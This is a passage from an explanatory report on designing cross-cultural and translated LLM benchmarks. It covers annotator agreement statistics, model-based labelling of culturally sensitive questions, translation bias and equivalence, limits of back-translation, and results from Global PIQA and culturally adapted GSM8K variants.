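Thellmann and colleagues avoided this problem by having native speakers label questions from native sets. Their main aim was to find out when a translated test can stand in for a native one, which required reliable labels. They took 100 questions in each of Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish, from sources such as school exams, citizenship tests and a broadcaster's quizzes. Three professional annotators per language independently chose the type of knowledge each question required (none, cultural, regional or dialect) and separately marked the question as sensitive or agnostic.

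| Language | Sensitive by majority | All three agreed | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 97 of 100 | 84% | .89 | .25 | .88 |
| Estonian | 22 of 100 | 91% | .94 | .83 | .91 |
| Lithuanian | 66 of 100 | 80% | .87 | .72 | .75 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 75 of 100 | 65% | .77 | .44 | .60 |
| Swedish | 59 of 100 | 83% | .89 | .77 | .78 |

The last two columns adjust agreement for chance in different ways, as the Danish case below shows. Norwegian has the lowest raw agreement, with a split vote on about a third of the questions.

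Annotators found it harder to agree on the type of knowledge. All three chose the same type for 269 of the 500 questions, and for 23 questions each chose a different type. Much of the difficulty comes from telling "cultural" from "regional", because a question about the Danish parliament could reasonably be either. Designers can avoid this distinction, since the three classes don't depend on it.

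### Models as annotators

Paying three professionals to label every question is expensive, so Thellmann and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, as a labeller. They refined its instructions on part of Global MMLU Lite. It matched the human majority on 90.6% of the 500 native questions but only 73.3% of the 217 Lite questions not used for this refinement.

GPT-5.2 found just 61.7% of the sensitive Lite questions. Thellmann and colleagues attribute this to cues that are only implicit in questions of English origin, such as a price in dollars. By contrast, questions written for a Danish citizenship test name Danish institutions openly. The many tied votes in the Lite version are another likely cause, because a model can't reliably match the majority when votes are split almost evenly.

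The 90.6% should also be read with caution. GPT-5.2 matched the human majority on 92 of the 100 Danish questions, but a rule that called every question sensitive would have matched it on 97. The model identified none of the three agnostic Danish questions, labelling them all as sensitive. Over all five languages, it wrongly called 35 agnostic questions sensitive and missed 12 sensitive ones.

The same tendency was much stronger in an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to translate English benchmarks into 61 languages, then asked it whether cultural background would definitely change a question's meaning or correct answer in the new language, telling it to answer "No" if unsure. GPT-4o flagged far more questions than human experts did. In a check covering 16 languages, the experts confirmed only about 13% of the 12,014 items it had flagged. They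 marked about 5% of the items it had not flagged, so the flags were somewhat informative.

The rates behind those averages vary widely between languages. Experts confirmed 54% of the flags in Chinese and 1.3% in Vietnamese. In Dutch, they marked 23% of both the flagged and the unflagged items, so the flags did not predict their judgments. German experts confirmed only 4% of the flags. It seems unlikely that Dutch and German culture differ enough to explain this gap, so the experts probably applied different standards.

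In individual cases, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to flag questions involving religion, regional knowledge or obscure cultural references even when the answer stayed the same. In effect, it was judging whether a question requires knowledge of a particular culture or region, which is Singh and colleagues' criterion, instead of following its instructions to judge whether the answer changes. For example, a question about the first US president requires knowledge of America, but its answer is the same when the question is asked in Thai.

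If a designer deletes every flagged question, over-flagging removes usable ones. Han and colleagues kept the same questions in every language, so a question removed in one language was removed from all 61. This filter and the filters for poor translation together removed 28% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That may be acceptable for a test of universal concepts, but a test of cultural knowledge would lose its most useful questions. It is safer to use the model for a first pass and have people in each culture check the flagged questions and a random sample of the rest.

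### Why Danish agreement looks both poor and excellent

For the Danish questions, Fleiss' kappa is .25, which most researchers would call poor agreement, while Gwet's AC1 is .88, which most would call excellent. Both are calculated from the same 300 ratings, of which 277 were "sensitive".

All three annotators agreed on 84 questions and split two to one on the other 16. Three annotators make three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous question, but only one pair agrees on a split question. The average agreement between pairs is therefore:

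*(84 × 1 + 16 × 1/3) ÷ 100 = 0.893*

Some of this agreement could come from chance. Both coefficients correct for it with the same formula:

*(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The formula gives the annotators' improvement over chance agreement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. Nobody can observe chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that it is calculated from a model of how annotators would have assigned labels without any real agreement, and that the two coefficients use different models.

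Fleiss' kappa assumes that the annotators would have given out labels at random in the proportions actually seen, here 92.3% "sensitive" and 7.7% "agnostic". Two such annotators would both say "sensitive" or both say "agnostic" this often:

*0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858*

*kappa = (0.893 − 0.858) ÷ (1 − 0.858) = 0.25*

The Danish annotators could hardly beat this baseline, because anyone who says "sensitive" nearly every time will agree with anyone else who does.

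The statistician Kilem Gwet objected that this treats every rating as a random one. His AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on some questions, and that heavily one-sided labels are a sign of little guessing. With two labels, it estimates the share of guesswork as 4 × 0.923 × 0.077 = 0.284. Guesses between two labels agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of that, 0.142:

*AC1 = (0.893 − 0.142) ÷ (1 − 0.142) = 0.88*

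With two labels, the two estimates of chance agreement always add to 1. They are equal when half the ratings are "sensitive" and differ more as the labels become more one-sided. The Swedish annotators agreed about as often as the Danish ones, but the Swedish labels were much more balanced, so their two coefficients are nearly equal, at .77 and .78.

Statisticians disagree about which coefficient to trust. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes AC1 as more stable when one label dominates and notes that some recent studies report it alongside kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's objection with the view that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the rated items are nearly all alike. On that view, the low kappa is appropriate because the Danish sample gave annotators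 few chances to show that they could tell the labels apart. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a related caution that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa because the two measure different things.

The raw counts are more helpful here than either coefficient. The published totals allow only one breakdown of the Danish votes:

| Votes on a question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Three "sensitive" | 82 |
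| Two "sensitive", one "agnostic" | 15 |
| One "sensitive", two "agnostic" | 1 |
| Three "agnostic" | 2 |

When one annotator called a question sensitive, another agreed 94% of the time, compared with only 30% for agnostic. Designers can therefore rely on these labels to choose sensitive Danish questions. Those who want agnostic questions, for example to test command of Danish separately from knowledge of Denmark, have only three, and the annotators were unanimous on just two of them.

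It therefore makes sense to publish the vote counts and the agreement for each label, with kappa and AC1 as a supplement. This would also help readers of Global MMLU, in which Singh and colleagues report agreement by subject using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is closely related to Fleiss' kappa, and one-sided labels affect it in much the same way. They found the most disagreement in moral scenarios, where every sampled question was labelled sensitive. Some of that apparent disagreement may come from the imbalance in labels alone.

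### Scoring how specific a practice is

The cultural specificity score described earlier replaces the yes-or-no label with a number. *Conceptual Cultural Index* calculates it by giving a language model a sentence and a list of countries, and asking how common the content is in each country on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages three runs and then applies this formula:

*score = commonness in the target culture − average commonness in the comparison cultures*

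Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means something is common in the target culture and rare elsewhere, and a score near 0 means it is about equally common in both. A negative score means it is more common elsewhere.

The result depends on which countries the designer compares. Take the sentence "Take off your shoes at the entrance", with Japan as the target, and suppose a model gives these invented ratings: Japan 0.98, South Korea 0.95, China 0.75, the United States 0.25, Brazil 0.20 and France 0.20. The paper uses two sets of comparison countries, one with Japan's neighbours and one without:

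*with neighbours (South Korea, China, United States): 0.98 − (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.33*

*without neighbours (Brazil, France, United States): 0.98 − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.76*

The same custom looks widely shared in one comparison and distinctively Japanese in the other. Both numbers are correct, but the comparison should use the countries the test covers, because whether a concept counts as universal, shared or culture-specific depends on which cultures are tested.

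An average over many countries can also hide a close counterpart in one of them. The paper's default list has 19 countries, so Japan is compared with 18 others. A practice that is universal in Japan and South Korea and unknown in the other 17 would score 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. That score suggests a culture-specific concept, but a test that includes Korean would have to treat it as shared. The designer can catch such cases by also checking the highest rating among the comparison countries.

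The researchers tested the score on 400 short sentences, 200 about Japanese customs and 200 about ordinary events that could happen anywhere. GPT-5 wrote the sentences, and the researchers removed duplicates and clear mistakes. As a baseline, they asked each model to rate directly, with a single number, how specific each sentence was to Japan. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence about Japanese customs scores higher than a randomly chosen general one. Guessing would give .50.

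| Model | Direct rating | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .816 | .884 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .803 | .796 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B (Japanese) | .842 | .945 |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b (Japanese) | .768 | .908 |
| gpt-oss-20b | .963 | .956 |

The formula did better than the direct rating for three of the models, especially the two trained for Japanese, and slightly worse for Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Since gpt-oss-20b was the best model under both methods, a designer with access to a strong model may gain little accuracy from the formula. But the formula also provides a rating for each country, which people from that country can check.

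The test was also fairly easy, and Japan was the only target culture. The researchers asked GPT-5 for sentences about either Japan-specific customs or very ordinary events, so few should have fallen in between. Even so, their instructions gave "Take off your shoes at the entrance" as an example of a Japan-specific sentence, which many Koreans would dispute.

Some evidence suggests that the score reflects a real difference between questions. The paper applied it to JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test of everyday knowledge. Qwen2.5 correctly answered 94.0% of the questions with scores up to 0.1, but only 87.3% of those with scores between 0.8 and 0.9. The accuracy of the Japanese model llm-jp fell less, from 96.7% to 94.2%. llm-jp had more Japanese training, so its accuracy should fall less if high-scoring questions need more knowledge of Japan.

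### What labels and scores miss

A binary label for cultural sensitivity puts culture-specific concepts in the same group as shared concepts that cultures interpret differently. "What do Māori call the greeting in which two people press their noses together?" and "What does it mean when someone nods?" are both culturally sensitive because they require cultural knowledge. But the first has the same right answer everywhere, while the second needs a separate answer key for Bulgaria, where a nod has traditionally meant "no". If a model scores low on a group that mixes the two, the designer can't tell whether it lacks local facts or applies one culture's interpretation to another.

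A specificity score misses differences in meaning, as with the owl. Nodding traditionally means "no" in Bulgaria and "yes" in Germany, but if a model rates it at 0.95 in both countries, nodding gets a score of 0, the same as drinking water.

A designer can partly fix this by scoring the sign together with its meaning. "People nod to say no" might get 0.80 for Bulgaria and 0.05 for Germany, which gives a score of 0.75. *Conceptual Cultural Index* similarly scores each JCommonsenseQA question together with its correct answer. But designers can find a different reading this way only if somebody has already thought of it and written it down.

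The two questions that Singh and colleagues and Han and colleagues asked separately would sort all three classes if annotators answered both, after removing any culture's name from the item where the question still makes sense without it:

| Invented item | Needs cultural knowledge? | Answer changes with the culture? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many lamps are on each step if a family spreads 24 over six steps? | No | No | Universal |
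| What does it mean when someone nods? | Yes | Yes | Shared, read differently |
| What do Māori call the greeting in which two people press their noses together? | Yes | No | Culture-specific |

The *hongi* question has to keep the word "Māori", because it asks for a Māori name.

The annotators have to come from all the cultures tested. A German annotator may well label the question about nodding as needing no cultural knowledge, since everyone they know nods to say yes. Three Germans would probably make the same mistake, so every agreement statistic would be high. A Bulgarian annotator who answers the question differently would expose the mistake, so the designer should compare the answers people give in each culture as well as the labels they choose.

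## What translation keeps and what it loses

"What does it mean when someone nods?" is easy to translate into Bulgarian, but the Bulgarian version needs a different answer key. Translation can also change how difficult a question is without changing its answer. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997), an overview for psychologists, gives the example of a test item that asks where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish for "webbed feet" is literally "swimming feet", so a correct Swedish translation contains a strong hint that the English lacks.

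A translator tries to keep the meaning of the words. But even a faithful translation of a test question can change what people need to know to answer it, how hard the answer is to find, or which answer is right.

### Kinds of bias and equivalence

Psychologists speak of bias when a difference in scores does not reflect a difference in the ability they want to measure. Equivalence is the absence of bias. Both are properties of a particular comparison, not of the test alone. Van de Vijver and Tanzer point out that a test may be biased between Germans and Japanese but not between Germans and Danes. Similarly, a set of translated questions may be good enough to compare a model's performance in German and Danish, but not in German and Japanese.

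Construct bias occurs when two versions of a test measure different things. He and van de Vijver (2012) explain in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* that filial piety means respecting, caring for and loving one's parents in most cultures, but the Chinese idea also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility for them. If a test item were "Mei's parents have retired. What does a good daughter do for them?" and the answer key were "visit them often", the key would cover only part of the Chinese idea, and better wording wouldn't fix that. He and van de Vijver advise researchers to compare only the parts of a concept that all the cultures recognise, and to admit that the test leaves something out.

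Method bias comes from how people take the test, and it tends to shift scores on all items. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a study in which Scottish and Zambian children sorted toy animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better with photographs of the same toys. In another study, over 90% of Austrian students finished a reasoning test in the standard 25 minutes, compared with 55% of Chilean students. When the researchers lifted the time limit, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

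Language models can run into a similar limit. Suppose an item reads "Explain in at most 100 tokens why we see lightning before we hear thunder." Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text, and many models use far more of them for Amharic than for English. An explanation in Amharic would therefore have to be much shorter to fit the limit.

Item bias, or differential item functioning, affects single questions, such as the Swedish one about the bird. Whether an item is biased can depend on what the designer wants to claim. "What is the capital of Poland?" is a fair test of whether pupils know that fact, but it favours pupils in central Europe over those in Australia if it is used to measure geographical knowledge in general.

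The bias that remains determines which scores a designer can compare. Suppose model A scores 80% in Czech and 72% in Thai, while model B scores 70% and 62%. Psychologists distinguish three levels of equivalence:

- **Construct equivalence** means that both versions measure the same thing. The designer can check whether the scores relate to other tests in the same way in both languages, but cannot compare the scores themselves.
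- **Measurement unit equivalence** means that a point is worth the same in both versions but the scales start from different places, as with Celsius and Kelvin. If the Thai version is eight points harder for every model, A really does lead B by ten points in both languages. But A may be just as good in Thai as in Czech.
- **Scalar equivalence** means that both the unit and the starting point are the same. Only then does the difference between 80% and 72% show that A is weaker in Thai.

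He and van de Vijver illustrate the middle level with miles and kilometres. The example is confusing because the two scales have the same zero but different units.

The scores in the usual table of one score per language can be compared only if there is scalar equivalence. Either method bias or item bias can destroy that equivalence, even if both language versions measure the same thing.

The International Test Commission, which publishes standards for psychological and educational testing, treats translation as one part of a longer process. Its *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Three cover what to settle beforehand, five cover test development, four cover evidence that the versions are comparable, and six cover administration, scoring and documentation. A benchmark team that only translates its items before publishing scores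 has not shown that those scores are comparable.

### How a correct translation changes an item

When the target language has no word for a concept, the translator can borrow the word, explain it or use the nearest equivalent. In the item "What do Mexican cooks use a *molinillo* for?", borrowing the word keeps the question as hard as it was. Explaining it as "chocolate whisk" gives away the answer, and replacing it with "whisk" makes the question about whisking eggs and cream.

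**A wider or narrower word** can cause problems in either direction of translation. English has one common word for rice, while Indonesian has *padi* for the plant, *beras* for the uncooked grain and *nasi* for the cooked food. A translator who sees the answer option "rice" without the question "Which crop grows in flooded fields?" may choose *nasi* instead of *padi*. An Indonesian test might include a question about how to turn *beras* into *nasi*. Translated literally, it becomes a question about how to turn rice into rice. Using "uncooked rice" and "cooked rice" makes the question clearer but includes the answer in it.

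Grammar can also give clues to the correct answer. Suppose a model has to complete "She drove in the nail with the ..." with "hammer", "saw" or "file". In Spanish, the word for hammer is masculine and the other two are feminine, so a translation that ends in the masculine article *el* leaves only one possible answer. *Recovered in Translation* (2026), a paper on automating benchmark translation, warns that translating without context can cause inconsistencies and grammatical errors.

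**Politeness and register** can disappear or become too obvious in translation. In an English item, someone might say "Can you help me?", and the model must use the rest of the scene to judge whether the speaker is more likely to be talking to a close friend or a stranger. A German translator has to choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, and either choice largely reveals the answer. If the item was originally German, the English translation loses the clue that made it answerable.

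**Familiarity** with the content can change even when the translation is accurate. He and van de Vijver describe a South African study with two versions of a cognitive test, one based on Afrikaans culture and the other on Tswana culture. Children from each group did better on the version designed for them. Similarly, a question about baseball may translate easily into Swahili, but a model will have been trained on much less text about baseball in Swahili than in English.

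An answer key may still reflect the source culture after translation. In Moral Scenarios, one of the largest subjects in MMLU, models judge whether characters in short stories do something clearly wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that the instructions specify "moral standards in the US". A faithful Arabic translation therefore tests in Arabic how well a model understands American moral standards, and reveals little about how well it understands moral judgements in Egypt or Morocco. If the translator removes the reference to the United States to make the question sound less foreign, the key may be wrong for some stories, because the item now tests a shared concept that cultures interpret differently.

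**Unnatural text** is harder to identify because every word may be correct. Linguists use the term translationese for the traces translation leaves in a text, such as sentence patterns carried over from the source language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, warns that developers who rely on translated tests may end up optimising models for unnatural constructions instead of authentic usage. Odd phrasing may lower a model's scores by confusing it, but it might raise the scores of a model trained mostly on English, which could find English-sounding Icelandic easier than the language Icelanders actually write.

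Outright translation errors have a clearer effect. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that models were measurably less accurate on items with translation errors, even after controlling for faults in the English original and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. Reviewers for Global MMLU edited 36.9% of the machine translations they checked, though some edits only improved the style.

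Translated tests may also be worse at predicting what local people think of a model. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites a large review in which scores on translated benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.47 with local human judgements, compared with 0.68 for native benchmarks. But *Gold vs. Translation* points out that the review did not control for general model strength. Strong models tend to do well everywhere, which could explain part of the difference.

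### Why back-translation can pass a bad item

Back-translation is a common check. One translator translates the item into the target language, and a second independently translates it back. The designer then compares the result with the original. This catches omissions, misread words and lost negatives, even if the designer can't read the target language.

It is much worse at finding the problems described above. All three examples in this table, which come from van de Vijver and Tanzer, would probably pass.

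| Original | Translation | Likely back-translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | Swedish: "swimming feet" | Webbed feet | The Swedish word hints at the answer |
| Butterflies in the stomach, as a sign of anxiety | Dutch: *vlinders in je buik* | Butterflies in your stomach | The Dutch phrase often describes falling in love |
| Corruption | Korean: *pup'ae* | Corruption | Americans condemned it as immoral, Koreans for the harm it does to government and society |

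The Korean comparison dates from 1981, so attitudes may have changed, but it shows that two words dictionaries treat as equivalent can still lead people to different answers to "Why is corruption bad?"

These items pass back-translation because the second translator undoes what the first one did. If translators conventionally use two terms for each other, the original term comes back, whatever the translated term suggests to its readers. A skilled second translator also tidies up clumsy sentences, which hides translationese from the designer. Back-translation can even make a better translation look less accurate than the flawed one, as it would if a Swedish version avoided the hint by mentioning "skin between the toes". Comparing two English texts also won't show that the answer key is wrong for Sweden.

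Automatic scores for translation quality have similar weaknesses. *From Words to Worlds* compared five standard measures with human judgements of whether Chinese cultural expressions had kept their meaning in English. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45, while a measure designed for the purpose reached 0.68. The annotators were strict. They rejected a translation that used "persuasion" and "force" where the reference had "coaxing" and "coercion", although many readers would accept it.

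A translation can also be grammatical but culturally poor. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated translations by seven language models. The study found that grammatical accuracy and cultural quality diverged sharply, and that figurative language was a persistent problem.

A committee is better at spotting such problems, especially if its members know the language, the culture and the subject of the test. Researchers who translate questionnaires for medical patients often have two people translate independently and then combine the best of both versions. They also interview patients, asking them to answer the questions and explain in their own words what each one means.

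A benchmark designer can do the same with a small group of native speakers who haven't seen the original. If several Swedes explain that they chose "near a lake" because the bird has swimming feet, the designer has found the hint. Wrong answers from people who clearly know the subject are another warning sign.

### The argument that some concepts are unalignable

Hsieh and Lian argue that some concepts, which they call unalignable, have no faithful translation, however careful the translator is. They reject the assumption, described earlier, that every concept has an equivalent that can be translated back without real loss. The main candidates for unalignable concepts are honorifics, terms whose meanings have built up over time, and pragmatic markers (expressions that depend heavily on the situation and the relationship between speakers).

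Hsieh and Lian base their definition on how people use a phrase. Thompson and colleagues used one embedding, or list of numbers, for each word, but Hsieh and Lian use one for each occurrence of a phrase in its context. Each embedding is a point in a space where similar uses are close together, and all the points for one concept in one language form a "usage cloud". In their example, the cloud for the Mandarin *xīnkǔ le* (roughly "you've worked hard") has four regions: superiors speaking to subordinates, colleagues speaking to each other, shops and other service encounters, and irony. They draw the cloud for "good job" without divisions.

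A translation is then a mapping, written τ, from the Chinese cloud to the English one. It has to meet two conditions:

*M1: ‖τ(μ₁) − μ₂‖ < ε*

*M2: τ preserves rankₖ(v) for each use v*

In M1, μ₁ is the centre of the Chinese cloud and μ₂ is the centre of the English one. After the mapping, the distance between them must be smaller than a chosen tolerance, ε, so the two phrases must mean roughly the same on average. In M2, rankₖ(v) lists the *k* uses closest to *v*, in order. Uses that were neighbours in Chinese must remain neighbours in English.

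A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the first condition can hold while the second fails. Suppose the four uses of *xīnkǔ le* lie on a line at 0 (to a subordinate), 2 (between colleagues), 3 (in a shop) and 11 (ironic), so their centre is 4. Suppose every use of "good job" lies at 4. The mapping sends all four Chinese uses to 4, so the centres match. But in Chinese the use between colleagues is closer to the shop use than to the ironic one, and the mapping loses this difference.

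A concept is α-unalignable if no mapping can satisfy both conditions, where α sets how much distortion is too much. Hsieh and Lian describe two other ways this can happen. The meaning may drift over time, so no single translation fits both old and new uses, or the target word may capture only some dimensions of the original.

The conclusion depends on requiring the mapping to send each Chinese use to an actual use of the English phrase. If the mapping could shift the whole Chinese cloud until its centre matched the English one, every pair of phrases would pass both conditions. The example is also less clear-cut than it looks, since English speakers often say "good job" ironically too.

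A bigger difficulty for test designers is that the clouds depend on the encoder, the model that turns text into numbers, so a concept may be unalignable with one encoder and alignable with another. Hsieh and Lian consider this a strength because they want to diagnose individual models, but a designer usually needs one set of items for many models. The result also depends on the values chosen for ε, *k* and α, and with loose enough tolerances every concept is alignable.

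The behavioural evidence is indirect. Hsieh and Lian report that failures on FLORES-200, a translation benchmark covering about 200 languages, vary with language family and the amount of data available, but not with script. Scores on LOBSTER, a set of linguistics olympiad puzzles, also vary with language family. Both results fit their argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models have seen less or poorer text in some families. Both are also comparisons of whole languages, so they can't show that a particular concept such as *xīnkǔ le* is unalignable.

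Hsieh and Lian also examined the internal activity of nine models they trained to translate Yami, the language of the Tao people. In every model, the three languages with activity most similar to Yami's were related to it. But languages with more text also tended to be less similar to Yami (corpus size and distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88). When Hsieh and Lian restricted part of the training to neurons that seemed specific to Yami, the models showed no clear advantage over models trained with randomly chosen neurons. They interpret this to mean that the models encode a pattern this method can't exploit, but acknowledge that nine models are too few to rule out a benefit.

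They propose that designers report four measures for each concept in place of a single score:

| Measure | What it compares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-Consistency | Distances between uses before and after a round-trip translation | 1 − rank correlation |
| Pragmatic-Load Disagreement | The model's choice among three replies and the most common choice of native speakers | Model's disagreement − (1 − agreement among native speakers) |
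| Manifold-Curvature Mismatch | The shapes of the two clouds | Differences in dimension and density, and the mismatch left after the best alignment |
| Representation–Intervention Gap | What researchers can detect in a model's activity and what they can change by intervening there | Detectability − effect of the intervention |

High values indicate problems on all four measures, including Cycle-Consistency, despite its name. Cycle-Consistency relies on a round trip, so it can miss the same things as back-translation. According to Hsieh and Lian, the most common failure of current benchmarks is a good (low) Cycle-Consistency score combined with high Pragmatic-Load Disagreement.

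Pragmatic-Load Disagreement looks the most practical of the four, since it needs only native speakers and the model's answers. If a model differs from the most common native choice on 40% of the items, and native speakers disagree with each other 15% of the time, the result is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The measures still need testing on real benchmarks, especially to see whether high values correspond to items that native speakers consider mistranslated. Hsieh and Lian call the Yami study a first test, not a confirmation.

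Even designers who don't accept the theory can use one of their recommendations, which is to write several translations of an item in different registers and allow "no faithful gloss" as an answer. For *xīnkǔ le*, that would stop a benchmark from giving full marks for "good job" in every situation.

### Translate, adapt, replace or drop

Psychologists choose whether to translate a test closely, adapt it by changing some of the items, or assemble a new one. A benchmark designer can make the same choice for each item, or drop the item.

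| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Native speakers understand the item as intended and need the same knowledge to answer it | A family spreads 24 Diwali lamps over six steps |
| Adapt | A detail gets in the way of what the item tests | "Skin between the toes" replaces "swimming feet" |
| Replace | The purpose makes sense in the target culture but the content does not | A new Mandarin item about thanking a colleague replaces one based on "good job" |
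| Drop | Nothing in the target culture would test the same thing | An item depends on an English pun |

Changing the original as well is often easier. In decentering, researchers develop the versions together and remove whatever ties the test to one language or culture, such as place names and currencies that are irrelevant to the ability they want to measure. The English bird item, for example, could also say "skin between the toes" so that the two versions match again. Only designers who control the source text can do this freely. If a team translating MMLU changed the English items, its scores would no longer be comparable with published English results.

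Each step away from close translation makes it harder to compare scores. He and van de Vijver warn that fitting a test to one culture can be incompatible with keeping it comparable across cultures. If a designer adapts some items, the simplest solution is to compare languages only on the unchanged ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates each item's difficulty separately from each test taker's ability, can sometimes use the adapted items too, but it needs enough common items to link the versions. If the designer replaces every item, the scores are no longer directly comparable.

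Dropping items keeps the remaining ones comparable, but it can remove a large part of the test. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a comparison of American and Nigerian students in which researchers had to discard 24 of the 46 items in an intelligence test labelled "culture fair". Dropping items can also make the test less representative, because items about greetings, family duties and humour are likely to go first, while arithmetic items stay. A designer who drops every problematic item may end up with a "cross-cultural" test that covers only universal concepts.

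## Writing questions on universal concepts

A cross-cultural test can't consist only of questions on universal concepts, but it needs some to measure how well a model handles a language, regardless of what it knows about a place. Few questions are universal in their first draft, even when they are about things as common as sugar and water.

### A parallel set in 131 language varieties

The parallel set of *Global PIQA* began as 109 four-option questions written by two native English speakers. The writers took ideas from older English-language tests of common sense and from a few native-set questions that leading models had got wrong. Of the 109 questions, 67 concerned the properties of objects and how objects affect each other, 25 concerned space, 23 what people can do with an object, 13 time and 13 counting. Some questions covered more than one of these topics.

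The two authors wrote complete questions instead of sentences for the model to finish, because word order differs between languages. In "To cut the bread, she used a ...", the missing tool comes last. Japanese and Turkish sentences normally end with the verb, so the gap would be in the middle.

Two of Google's Gemini models produced the first translations. They translated each question and option separately, because they sometimes corrected the deliberately wrong options when given everything together. This caused other errors, such as options whose grammatical gender didn't match the question. Native speakers then checked that every translation was accurate and sounded natural. They also had to confirm that the answer marked as correct was still correct in their language and the other three were still wrong, which is essential for a universal item.

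On average, the speakers changed about 25 characters per question, or 13% of the text. Speakers of Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, changed an average of 274 characters per question, so they must have rewritten nearly everything.

The checks found problems with questions that seem fine in English. One involved melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped six questions for all language varieties because they were ambiguous, either in English or after translation. They dropped two more, which involved compass directions, only for Ekpeye, because its translator reported that it has no terms for north, south, east or west. That left 103 questions, or 101 for Ekpeye.

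Other designers facing this choice can remove a question from only one language and keep it for the others, but the scores are then based on slightly different sets of questions. Removing two questions out of 103 can shift a score by about two points at most, which is small compared with the gaps between languages.

### Scores by language

The table gives the best score that any model reached in eleven of the languages.

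| Language | Best score on the parallel set |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Swahili | 98% |
| Japanese | 97% |
| Yoruba | 93% |
| Lingala | 92% |
| Bambara | 89% |
| Russian Buryat | 89% |
| Urhobo | 66% |
| Isoko | 60% |
| Idoma | 37% |
| Ekpeye | 33% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, which is the 68-point gap that *Global PIQA* reports in its summary. The other six commercial models have gaps of 66 to 79 points.

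Random guessing would reach 33% or more about one time in twenty. Since seven commercial models took the test, it may be that none of them could read Ekpeye at all. Whether the questions work well in Ekpeye is less certain. At least one speaker checked each question, but *Global PIQA* reports human scores only for the native set. If a few Ekpeye speakers answered nearly all of the 101 questions correctly, we could be much more confident in the diagnosis.

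The top scores on the set now differ little between languages. The best score is at least 90% in all but six of the 131 varieties, and the best scores in English and Japanese differ by only three questions. Smaller models still show clear differences between languages. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, averages 88% in European languages and about 61% in sub-Saharan African languages.

Questions that native speakers changed little are still largely in Gemini's wording, which may give Gemini models a slight advantage in comparisons with other models.

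### Local details in neutral questions

Culture also enters a universal set through small details. In each of these invented questions, an ordinary detail carries part of the answer.

| Detail | Question | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria and José are waiting for a bus. He is late for work. Who is late? | José is a man's name |
| Food | How many slices of bread do you need for two sandwiches? | Whether a sandwich has a top. Danish open sandwiches need one slice each |
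| Money | Ben has three quarters and a dime. How many cents does he have? | The values of American coins |
| Units | You cut a foot off a yard of ribbon. How many inches are left? | Two conversions that most of the world never uses |
| School | On Thursday, a teacher sets homework for the next school day. When is it due? | The school week. The answer is Friday in the United States and Sunday in Saudi Arabia |
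| Household object | In which room would you look for the washing machine? | Local housing. Many British homes have it in the kitchen |

In other questions, the same kinds of detail don't affect the answer. If Emily buys four bagels at two dollars each, you can work out that she spends eight dollars without knowing anything about bagels.

Decorative cultural details are very common in mathematics tests. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, used GPT-4o to search the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K for cultural details and corrected its results by hand. They found none in 121 questions. Of the other 1,198, 87% name a person, 32% contain a currency sign, 11% mention a food and 5% mention a family member. Their list of 54 types of detail does not include units of measurement, although a unit is far more likely than a name to change what a reader has to know.

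### Experiments with swapped details

Several teams have tested whether the cultural details in GSM8K problems matter by replacing them and keeping the arithmetic the same. Karim and colleagues made versions for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, all in English. Fourteen models tried each question three times, and a question counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Compared with the original problems, average accuracy fell by between 1.8 points on the Haitian version and 2.5 on the Somali one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points on any version, while that of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium fell by 6.3 on the Solomon Islands version.

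Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, found a larger effect in one small model. They adapted all 1,319 questions to five settings, again in English, and tested six open models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points on the African version and about 9 on the Japanese one. Gemma 3 27B was hardly affected and gained slightly on the Chinese version.

Unfamiliar culture doesn't explain all of these losses, because some of the swaps damaged the questions. In one Pakistani version, two people go door to door selling boxes of *sai bhaji*, a stew of spinach and lentils, instead of chocolate bars, and the model has to say how many *sai bhaji* are in a box. A Pakistani reader would find this odder than the original. Other versions replaced "wife" with *jija*, which means a sister's husband, and so changed the family relationships in the problem.

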